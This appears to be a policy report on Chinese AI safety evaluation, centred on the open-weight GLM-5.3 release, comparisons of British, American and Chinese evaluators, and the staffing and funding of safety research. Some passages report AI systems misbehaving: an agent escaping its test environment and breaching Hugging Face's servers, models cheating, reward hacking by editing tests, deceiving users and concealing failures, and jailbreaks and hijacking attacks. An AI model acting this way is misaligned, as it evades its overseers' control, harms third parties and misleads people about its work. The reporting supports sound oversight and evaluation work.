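The new licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review before an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion offers the model to others as a service. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai conducts the review itself. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change a model with almost no conditions. The new requirement may lead a few very large cloud companies to add safeguards of their own, but it doesn't apply to a small company or a criminal who runs the model privately.

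By 6 September Hugging Face, the site that hosts the weights, had counted 410,074 downloads. One user or automated system can download a model repeatedly, so fewer people than that had downloaded it. Users had also published three retrained versions and 37 compressed ones. The model's size offers some protection, because it has 753 billion parameters and even compressed versions need powerful hardware. That would stop most casual attackers, but probably not a well-funded group.

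Z.ai was less cautious with a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters. It released Flash's weights under the MIT licence while still holding back those of the main model. The cyber scores on the main model card do not cover Flash, so they can't be used to judge whether it needed similar precautions.

The delay also gave defenders little time to repair the flaws that Z.ai had found. When the company announced the model, it had publicly disclosed only 53 of the 2,436 flaws and was keeping the rest secret while it notified the affected projects. Once the weights were public, anyone with enough hardware could use the same model to search the same software for flaws. Z.ai could have protected the projects better by waiting until most of the serious flaws had been fixed.

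Z.ai defends the release by arguing that defenders need open tools too. Hugging Face had a practical reason to agree. When it was investigating a break-in involving OpenAI's models, the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took the opposite view. On 17 August he linked to the GLM-5.3 announcement and warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He runs a competitor that sells closed models and whose agents had carried out the Hugging Face attack. DeepLearning.AI thought the threat might be overstated, because British and American evaluators had found Kimi K3 far behind the best closed models at completing attacks. But GLM-5.3 scored well above K3 on ExploitBench, so the K3 result is only weak reassurance about GLM-5.3.

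### The promises of 2024

Two years earlier, Z.ai had promised to plan for such decisions. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, it joined companies from the United States and elsewhere in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories agreed to assess the risks of their most capable models, define the level at which a risk would become intolerable, and explain what they would do if a model approached it. They also agreed to publish these plans in a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025.

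In December 2024 China's AI industry alliance, the AIIA, published voluntary commitments that 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Elmgren and colleagues found that the text closely followed the Seoul commitments. Few Chinese companies had signed in Seoul, so the AIIA text gave voluntary commitments much wider support in China.

Elmgren and colleagues wrote that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by October 2025, and described compliance elsewhere as patchy. An anonymous reader commented below the article that DeepSeek and other major companies had disclosed in July 2025 how they were carrying out the AIIA commitments, and linked to a page on CAICT's website.

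The charge and the reply can both be true because they concern different promises. A company could report to the AIIA on its safety work without publishing the thresholds it promised in Seoul. The companies made the July disclosures themselves, through their industry's alliance. The disclosures may be accurate, but an outsider would need test results or an independent audit to confirm them.

The delay of GLM-5.3 improved on this record, because Z.ai publicly acted on a danger it had measured. It still fell short of the Seoul terms, under which a company should define intolerable risk before it has a finished model to sell. Z.ai has also worked with Concordia AI on a risk framework for open-weight models, but the GLM-5.3 model card doesn't mention the framework or any threshold from it.

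### How often companies publish safety results

The research firm SemiAnalysis counted how often Chinese developers publish results like these. It examined 857 releases between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. It looked for results for a particular version of a model on harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. The Russian security site SecurityLab summarised the findings in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026).

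| Published safety results | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Available at launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Published after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| Linked to a release, in total | 31 | 3.6% |
| None found | 813 | 94.9% |

The figures don't add up completely, though this doesn't affect the main finding. Six of the 31 releases with results are in neither the launch group nor the later one, and 13 of the 857 are in no category, perhaps because SemiAnalysis couldn't date or classify the evidence. When companies published results late, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. After a delay that long, users of an open model would have had copies for almost a year.

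Only three of the nine documents available at launch reported tests of abilities relevant to cyberattacks or biology, and the testing of GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper evaluation. Four of the nine covered behavioural safety. Reasoning models were hardly better documented than other models, with no published results for 93% of their releases.

SemiAnalysis counted publications, so its count does not distinguish a company that tested a model thoroughly and kept the results private from one that did no testing. The results of the CAC's compulsory tests, for example, are not published. The 857 releases counted over less than six years also probably include many minor versions, for which a new safety report would add little. Even so, nine documents from nine companies are very few for that period. A buyer who wants to compare how these companies' latest models handle biological risks would have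 to rely on outsiders such as Concordia AI.

Several companies became more open about their safety work in October 2026. Concordia AI reported on a new safety department at ByteDance and on DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking by agents. Reward hacking means exploiting a loophole to earn a reward without doing the task properly, as when an agent told to make a program pass its tests changes the tests instead. Z.ai looked for the same behaviour while training GLM-5.3. DeepSeek's work is relevant to loss of control because it concerns what a model does when its instructions and incentives differ.

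Concordia also reported that Moonshot had curbed the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. Limits on Moonshot's own service would not affect people who had already downloaded Kimi K3's weights. ByteDance's new department will be easier to judge once it publishes tests or delays a release as Z.ai did.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on a wider range of safety practices. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to respond. Seven experts, including Zeng Yi of the Beijing safety institute, then graded each company in six areas, and the Future of Life Institute averaged their grades. The numerical scale runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

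| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic (highest overall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | C+ (2.66) |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |

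Three companies failed overall: DeepSeek, the American company xAI (0.65) and the French company Mistral (0.33), which came last. Z.ai and Alibaba both ranked above xAI. The institute concluded that inadequate safety was a global problem, though its four highest grades went to three American companies and the American-owned Google DeepMind.

Z.ai and Alibaba did best on current harms, where both beat Meta and xAI. That area includes benchmarks for harmful answers and the protection of users' privacy, which are close to what Chinese regulators already check. All three Chinese companies failed risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, studies of how much a model helps people do harm, and outside testing before release. This pattern suggests that Chinese companies have built the skills their government requires and done much less beyond that.

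Some of the scoring probably puts Chinese companies at a disadvantage. The ten indicators for information sharing include answering the institute's own survey, reporting under a G7 process, signing the European Union's code of practice for AI models, and endorsing an October 2025 public statement on superintelligence. A Chinese company has less reason than an American one to do any of these, and customers can learn little from a refusal about whether the company's model is dangerous. The experts also chose their own weights and did not publish their individual grades, so the 0.01 difference between Z.ai and Alibaba is not meaningful.

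These objections matter less for risk assessment, where the indicators concern tests that a company either ran or didn't. But the panel could judge only what companies had published or reported in the survey, so undisclosed testing would have earned no credit here either. The evidence also predates GLM-5.3, so a later edition could give Z.ai credit for the delay and for testing hacking ability before it released the weights.

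### Why companies leave the standards to the state

The index criticises Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek in identical words for "passive deference to regulation", and calls complete reliance on government guidance a poor strategy for very advanced AI. Alvin Wang Graylin and colleagues found the same attitude in Shanghai, where developers told Graylin that they follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. Most treated safety as a legal obligation rather than a research goal of their own.

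Chinese developers have more incentive to pass the CAC's content test, which gives them access to the domestic market, than to test for dangerous capabilities, which brings no comparable benefit.

The government also rewards speed. According to SecurityLab, a state plan aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Competition is fierce, and Graylin noted that many of the models shown in Shanghai a year earlier had disappeared. Z.ai is losing money, and a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst called its finances "completely unsustainable" when GLM-5.3 came out. Z.ai could manage a two-week delay partly because it could sell access to the model in the meantime. Withholding the weights for six months would have been much harder for a company whose reputation depends on open models.

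A company that publishes a threshold, promising not to release a model above a certain level of hacking skill, gives an advantage to any rival that has made no such promise. It may also attract restrictions. The Jamestown Foundation expects the government to allow the free release of basic models, review frontier models for security, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. A developer that publicizes how dangerous its model is could give the government a reason to keep that model inside China.

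There is a reasonable argument for leaving these decisions to the state. Private companies have no obvious right to decide how much risk the public should bear, and they can easily withdraw their own promises. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development when their models approach dangerous limits. A Chinese company could fairly say that a binding rule would be worth more than any of those pledges.

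But the state has not yet written that rule, so companies have no official standard on hacking ability to follow. Officials have also given developers little reason to hesitate. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that the government did not regard any of them as an unacceptable risk. The export controls proposed in October might change that, but EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) points out that GLM-5.3 was already available to download.

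Foreign customers may provide a stronger incentive. Graylin found that Chinese developers earn an increasing share of their revenue abroad, where CAC approval matters little. A bank or cloud company that wants to use GLM-5.3 has good reason to ask how often it helps attackers and whether its safeguards still work after retraining. The largest cloud companies already have to undergo Z.ai's security review before reselling the model, and they could ask for the results of Z.ai's own two-week evaluation in return.

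## How British and American evaluation compares

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published no results on hacking ability, safeguards or agent hijacking. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published results on all three a month later. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have tested models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI test models from the same companies, which makes it possible to compare the evaluators' methods and findings.

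### CAISI's first DeepSeek report

In 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, an announcement by NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The difference in safeguards was much larger. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those built on frontier American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from a user's task.

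The political setting makes the report harder to take at face value. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI's tasks included looking for "malign foreign influence". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as a test of "American vs. adversary AI" and announced that "American AI dominates". Like the CAC, CAISI also judged models partly on their politics. It counted how often they repeated misleading Communist Party narratives, which does matter to some customers.

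CAISI's choice of which models to compare also affected the results. In 2025 it reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In May 2026 it found that the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model in that comparison, because CAISI had excluded those that performed much worse or had much higher prices.

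CAISI chose its capability tests more carefully, committing to a set of benchmarks before it saw V4 Pro's results. It found the model about eight months behind the leading American models, compared with about two months by DeepSeek's own figures. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can't train on private questions, which is a good reason to trust CAISI's figure over DeepSeek's, though outsiders can't check those questions for faults.

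### Counting the gap in months

Both institutes express a model's performance as a lag, the number of months between its release and that of an earlier American model that did about as well. In July 2026, AISI estimated this lag in hacking ability for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, and each model had five attempts at each. The 18 easiest suit a person with some technical background, while the eight hardest usually require ten years of cybersecurity experience. The second kind used simulated networks. In the main one, "The Last Ones", an attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model normally had ten runs.

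GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months earlier on the short tasks and Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, on the network. V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking in its time. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

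Estimates for GLM-5.3 are similar. CAISI put it about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index, which combines several cyber tests.

| Chinese model | Evaluator | Subject | Lag |
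|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields, including cyber | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General ability | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

A lag of a few months can correspond to a large difference in ability. CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates the chance of success as 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It then rescales ability so that every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

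The lag also depends on how fast the leaders improve. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat them. GLM-5.3 came close four months later, with an ExploitBench score of 54.4% as measured by Z.ai, compared with the 57.2% CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. The comparison is approximate because the two evaluators' scores for GLM-5.2 differed by three points. Japan's AI safety institute also found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

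Critics with opposing views on policy towards Chinese AI object to the emphasis on who is ahead. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants a tougher policy. His *Red Lines* (2026) argues for measuring what Chinese models can do in absolute terms, because a model that can run a cyberattack is a threat even if an American model is better. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) opposes a British ban on Chinese models but criticises governments for arguing about the race and neglecting what the models do. Both are right that a hospital can't judge whether its network is safe from how far Chinese models lag. AISI's count of completed attack steps is more useful for that.

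### Kimi K3 on a simulated network

In June Remler complained that the American government had published only three assessments of Chinese models, weeks or months after the models came out. He wanted future ones within 72 hours of a model's release. The next month AISI and CAISI published a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3, a week after its launch and four days before the planned release of its weights. They ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

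ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model can reach up to 16 milestones, from simple steps such as causing a crash to running any code on the target. The score is the share of milestones reached, so a model can do fairly well without completing an attack. K3 scored 32% in UK AISI / CAISI (2026). The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the final milestone, while the best American models reached it for an average of 20 flaws.

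On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. With so few runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 45%. An attacker can try repeatedly, so the average understates the risk. However, the test network was easier to attack than a well-run company's because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

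In *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks*, Uren (2026) took the results to mean that K3 is about six months behind. He expects Chinese regulators to eventually restrict very capable open models because hackers will use them in ways that embarrass the Party.

The joint test covered what K3 could do when told to attack, but not what it tended to do unprompted. Anzen Research, a little-known group that published its logs, tried to fill this gap with its own audit. The audit found that the rate of misaligned behaviour differed severalfold between two configurations of the same model. If that finding is correct, a single propensity score for K3 would be of little use without a description of the settings.

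### Safeguards on a downloaded model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most detailed of the government reports on safeguards. CAISI ran a downloaded copy of the model on its own cloud servers without extra filters, but tested the American models with the filters that ordinary customers get. This is a fair comparison for anyone who downloads GLM-5.2. Customers of Z.ai's own service may have more protection, and CAISI acknowledged that results could differ there.

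GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks, in which it had to develop an attack over up to 300 messages. Those tasks look like ordinary security work, with no stated criminal purpose. A bank of single questions, such as the one the CAC requires, would not reveal this weakness.

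In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. CAISI measured how willing the models were to answer and how detailed their answers were, but not whether the answers were correct. So none of these British and American reports measures how much a Chinese model could help someone make a biological weapon. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia have published more on that question, though their benchmarks have limits.

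None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks took control of a GLM-5.2 agent. CAISI then used software to search for new attacks, and GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than other open models but fewer than the American models. These results were much better than DeepSeek's in 2025.

In Anthropic's tests, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells only closed models, so it gains from this comparison. But Irregular, a private security company, also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the company's attack tasks. The two weeks of hardening before the release seem to have done little to stop someone from downloading the model and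 using it in an attack.

CAISI said its results were a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it had not retrained the model to remove its refusals. Shanghai AI Lab's biology tests also left out this retraining.

### The same software, with more time for the model

British and American evaluators use basic methods very similar to those used in China. CAISI ran its agent tests on Inspect, the British software that Shanghai AI Lab also uses, and both sides draw on many public benchmarks. They differ more in how much work they let a model do in each test. In its 2025 hacking test, Shanghai AI Lab gave each model one run of up to 30 messages at each challenge. CAISI allowed 300 messages for each ExploitBench task. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, for each run on its network.

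Tests with generous limits can be cheap to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one of AISI's network runs would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Price alone would not stop a Chinese laboratory from running such a test on a Chinese model. Building the network is harder than paying for the runs, because experts have to design the machines, the flaws and a path between them.

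CAISI also used newer hardware, running GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 chips, while Shanghai AI Lab ran most of its open models in 2025 on eight A100s. To check its setup, CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. It also found that mathematics scores fell by 5–10% without a prompt Z.ai recommended. AISI acknowledged that it had probably underestimated open models slightly because it had not tuned its setup to them.

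### Access depends on consent

| Body | Power over a release | Access before release |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | None | Voluntary, by agreement with developers |
| CAISI | None | Voluntary, by agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI |
| CAC | Can refuse to register a public service | Compulsory, but mainly to check content |
| CAICT | None | Only products that companies enter |
| Shanghai AI Lab | None known | None known |
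| Concordia AI | None | None known |

The British and American institutes' advantage is clearest when they test closed models. For the joint test and the GLM-5.2 report, the evaluators used versions of American models that only the developers could provide, with the outer safeguards switched off so that refusals would not hide the models' abilities. Shanghai AI Lab used the American models through ordinary online interfaces, where a filter could block a dangerous task and make a model seem less capable than it was.

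According to NIST, the British and American institutes jointly tested a model before its release, when the American one was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Britain's AISI has since signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind. CnAISDA, which had no testing staff of its own in 2025, has no known agreements of this kind with Chinese developers.

None of this gives the British or American institutes a right to see a model. Chatham House noted that the recent American approval windows for new models were also voluntary. Expertise and authority are therefore separate in all three countries, though China has a regulator that can make a company wait.

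The access gap is also much smaller for open models, since any Chinese university with enough computing power could have tested GLM-5.2 as AISI and CAISI did.

### Private evaluators

Western developers can also use private evaluators. METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, and Apollo Research studies whether models deceive people. Irregular tests models' hacking skills, and its work on GLM-5.3 shows what a specialist can add to a government test.

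GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical. Irregular also examined how GLM-5.3 reached correct answers in other tests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model repeatedly reproduced computer code from memory after the testers had told it not to. A benchmark that counted only correct answers would have recorded these answers as successes.

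China has at least one company doing similar work. Fangcun AI tested version 4.1 of DeepSeek's model and found large safety improvements, but also cases in which the model put finishing a task ahead of following its restrictions, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, said he wanted to draw attention to problems common to the industry, not to single out DeepSeek. Companies that hope to sell to developers, such as Fangcun and Irregular, have reason to be diplomatic. The government does not seem to mind independent testing of a leading Chinese model for these problems, since Global Times is state-run.

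China's lack of safety non-profits may also affect which subjects researchers choose. Nathan Labenz of The Cognitive Revolution pointed out that in the United States, a few people with an unpopular idea can persuade one wealthy patron to support them for years. Chinese university researchers have institutional careers to consider, which may make them less willing to spend years on a danger that officials and journals don't yet take seriously.

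### Safety research and what developers publish

Chinese safety research has grown quickly. Concordia's database recorded a couple of papers a month in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. Labenz estimated that researchers in the United States and other English-speaking countries publish between 50 and a few hundred a month. Chinese output would be about equal to the low end of that range and several times smaller than the high end. Both counts give a minor variation on an old experiment the same weight as an original method, and neither includes work that companies keep private.

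Developers differ more in what they publish about their own models. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model together with public tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major releases. SemiAnalysis didn't count American releases in the same way, so there is no comparable American figure for the 3.6% in the headline. The American share might also be low if the same method counted every minor version.

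Despite this weakness, China may well have people who can run the tests. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's cyber ability, safeguards and resistance to hijacking within about three weeks of its release, using only the public weights. Z.ai had the model before then and could have published similar results on launch day.

### Do two companies raise the American average?

CAISI's reports can't settle Labenz's claim that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the safety gap between the two countries. All the American models that CAISI named in its safeguard comparisons with DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 came from those two companies. CAISI's finding that "U.S. models" refuse more dangerous requests therefore describes the strongest part of the American industry and includes no results for Google, Meta or xAI.

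OpenAI and Anthropic account for a large part of the gap between American and Chinese companies, but probably not all of it. Z.ai and Alibaba ranked above xAI in the AI Safety Index, but at least two other American-owned companies did better than every Chinese company. Google's Gemini models did worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's but better than the Chinese models, both in the Beijing safety institute's tests of catastrophic risks and in Adam Gleave's jailbreak tests.

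The average hardly matters for some decisions. A company choosing a model needs to know about that particular model, whatever country it comes from. A criminal will look for the most capable model whose safeguards can be removed, and in the autumn of 2026 GLM-5.3 was a strong candidate for use in hacking. Anthropic's safeguards are better, but they can't stop someone who uses GLM-5.3 instead.

### The test failures of 2026

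OpenAI's models scored well on refusing harmful requests but were involved in the most serious testing failure of the year. During an internal evaluation in July 2026, they found an unknown flaw in other companies' software and escaped their sealed test environment. They moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with an internet connection, then broke into Hugging Face's servers. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. Labenz said that a person who did what OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had reportedly done would probably have committed a felony.

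Reuters found at least 20 studies in which agents built on Chinese models also deceived users, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions. It found no evidence that any had escaped their operators' control, as the American agents had. This may be partly because the American models are more capable. It may also be because OpenAI and Hugging Face announced their incident, while Chinese companies publish much less about their testing.

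In the same week as OpenAI's disclosure, AISI published research in which every model it tested sometimes cheated to reach a goal. Chatham House took this as evidence that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to how governments should control it.

The Hugging Face attack also exposed a limit of testing before release. It began inside OpenAI's research environment, before the voluntary American approval window would have opened, so even a good test of the finished model would have come too late. To prevent such an attack, an outside evaluator would need to inspect how a company runs its own experiments, and neither CAISI nor AISI has a legal right to do that. The CAC's filing rules don't cover models used only in-house, so a company in Beijing could run the same kind of experiment without any outside check.

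## Staff, funding and computing power

There seems to be no public figure for how many people in China evaluate frontier AI full-time. The usual substitute is a count of research papers. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety in the six months before May 2024. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites later Concordia counts of about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026.

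### What the paper count includes

Concordia counted papers and preprints to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. Concordia included only work on large general-purpose models or AI models for science, so the count leaves out a lot of safety research on smaller models. The count covers alignment, resistance to attacks, interpretability and watermarks, as well as tests for dangerous abilities. Alignment was the most common subject in 2024.

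| Period | Papers a month | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | "A couple" | The Cognitive Revolution |
| Seven months to late 2023 | 6 | Concordia AI |
| Six months to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 | Concordia AI |
| June 2025 | About 36 | EconoTimes |
| April 2026 | 57 | EconoTimes |
| Mid-2026 | 50 to 60 | The Cognitive Revolution |

All these figures come from Concordia's data, but the two for 2023 differ. The figure of six is more reliable, because Concordia published it with its counting rules and the months it covered. "A couple" may refer to early 2023, before those months, or may just be imprecise. Monthly output rose more than ninefold if it started at six papers, and 28-fold if it started at two.

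Some of that growth may come from the counting rules. A researcher who studied attacks on small image classifiers in 2023 would not have appeared in the database, but would appear after switching to large language models. Many AI researchers have made that switch, so the count can rise without anyone new entering the field.

### From papers to people

Concordia also looked for research groups that work on safety regularly. It listed any group with a member named among the last two or three authors, who are usually the senior researchers, on at least three safety papers in about a year. Eleven groups qualified in May 2024. The previous list, from October 2023, had 13, but Concordia had since raised its standard. It removed five groups, merged two at Tsinghua and added four.

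Most of the 11 were university groups in Beijing and Shanghai. Two of the others are hard to classify as Chinese evaluators, because Microsoft Research Asia belongs to an American company and the ByteDance researchers who did the relevant work were in the United States.

Eight of the 11 groups had a senior safety researcher with a high citation ranking or a best-paper award or nomination at a major conference. Concordia took this as a sign that the groups' future work would be good, though it called the measures incomplete and slow to change. They also measure academic success, and a well-cited professor may never have run an overnight hacking test or supervised an experiment with human volunteers.

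Converting papers into staff numbers requires a lot of guesswork, and plausible assumptions can give results that differ by a factor of ten. The April 2026 rate comes to 684 papers a year. If each paper had five authors, and each author worked on four such papers a year and spent a fifth of their time on them, the work would equal that of 171 full-time researchers. If each paper had ten authors, and each author worked on two papers a year and spent half their time on them, it would equal that of 1,710.

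Even an exact count of researchers wouldn't show how many evaluators there are. A research group can test a few models, publish the results and move on to other work, but an evaluation body has to repeat its tests whenever an important model comes out, keep its questions secret and replace tests that have become too easy. Researchers get little credit from journals and conferences for that work, and the students who do much of it at universities leave when they graduate.

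### A small number of jobs

ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* argues that China is short of AI safety jobs, not of people interested in them. The writer, who used to live in Beijing, met many talented people there who wanted to work on AI safety full-time. But apart from underfunded doctoral programmes and a handful of other positions, they had no established career path, and they were still expected to get a "real" job eventually. In San Francisco, Washington or London, the same interest can lead to a very well-paid career.

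This is one person's impression, and there seem to be no public pay figures to test it against, but it fits what is known about the employers. ChinaTalk points out that none of the large state-backed bodies works mainly on safety. CAICT is a very large think tank with many other duties, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) trains its own models. Shanghai AI Lab comes closest, with a dedicated safety programme and roughly a tenth of the papers in Concordia's database, but it also builds models. TC260's safety working group is influential but has few positions.

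Training is also scarce. The hub that opened at Tsinghua in July 2026 is the clearest attempt to bring young safety researchers together, but it is too new to have produced many evaluators.

China has no general shortage of AI talent. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China and that a growing number stay there to work. But these are AI researchers of every kind. Companies compete to hire them to build models, and a researcher who leaves a university safety group for such a job no longer works on evaluation, even if they stay in China. Nobody has published figures on how many make that move.

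Companies may start to offer more safety jobs. In autumn 2026 ByteDance's research unit, Seed, began recruiting ten researchers for an "Alignment and Preparedness" team in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. The team is meant to audit models at each stage of development, automate safety tests and prepare for future risks. The Paper, a state-backed newspaper, called it the first safety and alignment division at a Chinese frontier laboratory. Ten posts is small for a company of ByteDance's size, but large compared with the few openings ChinaTalk describes.

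### The people who test for content

Far more people test Chinese AI for forbidden content. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that companies spend many hours of staff time on the CAC's assessment, the overwhelming majority of it on political and social content.

A market has grown up around this work. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* counts more than 6,000 algorithm and chatbot filings with the CAC. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that companies use between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, at least ten times the minimum of 2,000. A company's safety report can exceed 100 pages. A five-person start-up faces the same requirements as large companies, which can meet them easily.

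Some start-ups can use Taobao, China's largest shopping site, to buy help with filings to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). ChinaTalk's writer messaged several sellers there while posing as a student company that had adapted one of Alibaba's models. The first sellers asked technical questions and broke off contact when the answers made no sense. After improving the story, the writer got as far as discussing a CAC filing and its price. More formal safety companies sell testing as a regular service.

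People who write thousands of questions, check the answers and measure how often a model refuses could do the same with requests for malware. They would need much more training to judge whether the malware works, or whether laboratory instructions would produce a dangerous virus. They also have little commercial reason to learn, because customers pay for help passing the CAC's assessment.

### Why so little charity reaches AI safety

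Charitable donations pay for many independent safety researchers in Western countries. A ChinaTalk writer estimates that Western donors give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, and predicts that the total will pass $1 billion in 2027, once the expected share sales of OpenAI and Anthropic have made more people rich. There is no comparable estimate for China, where ChinaTalk says independent AI safety has "basically no money".

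China has enough private wealth to change that. Forbes counts 539 Chinese billionaires with a combined $2.2 trillion, and 989 American ones with $8.4 trillion, just under four times as much. But Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, while American ones received $557 billion, about 27 times as much.

Western giving to AI safety equals between 0.04% and 0.11% of all American donations. The same share of China's $21 billion in total giving would be roughly $9 million to $23 million a year, which is small by American standards but enough to support several organisations the size of ByteDance's new team. China's low total giving therefore explains why its AI safety sector would be small, but not why it hardly exists.

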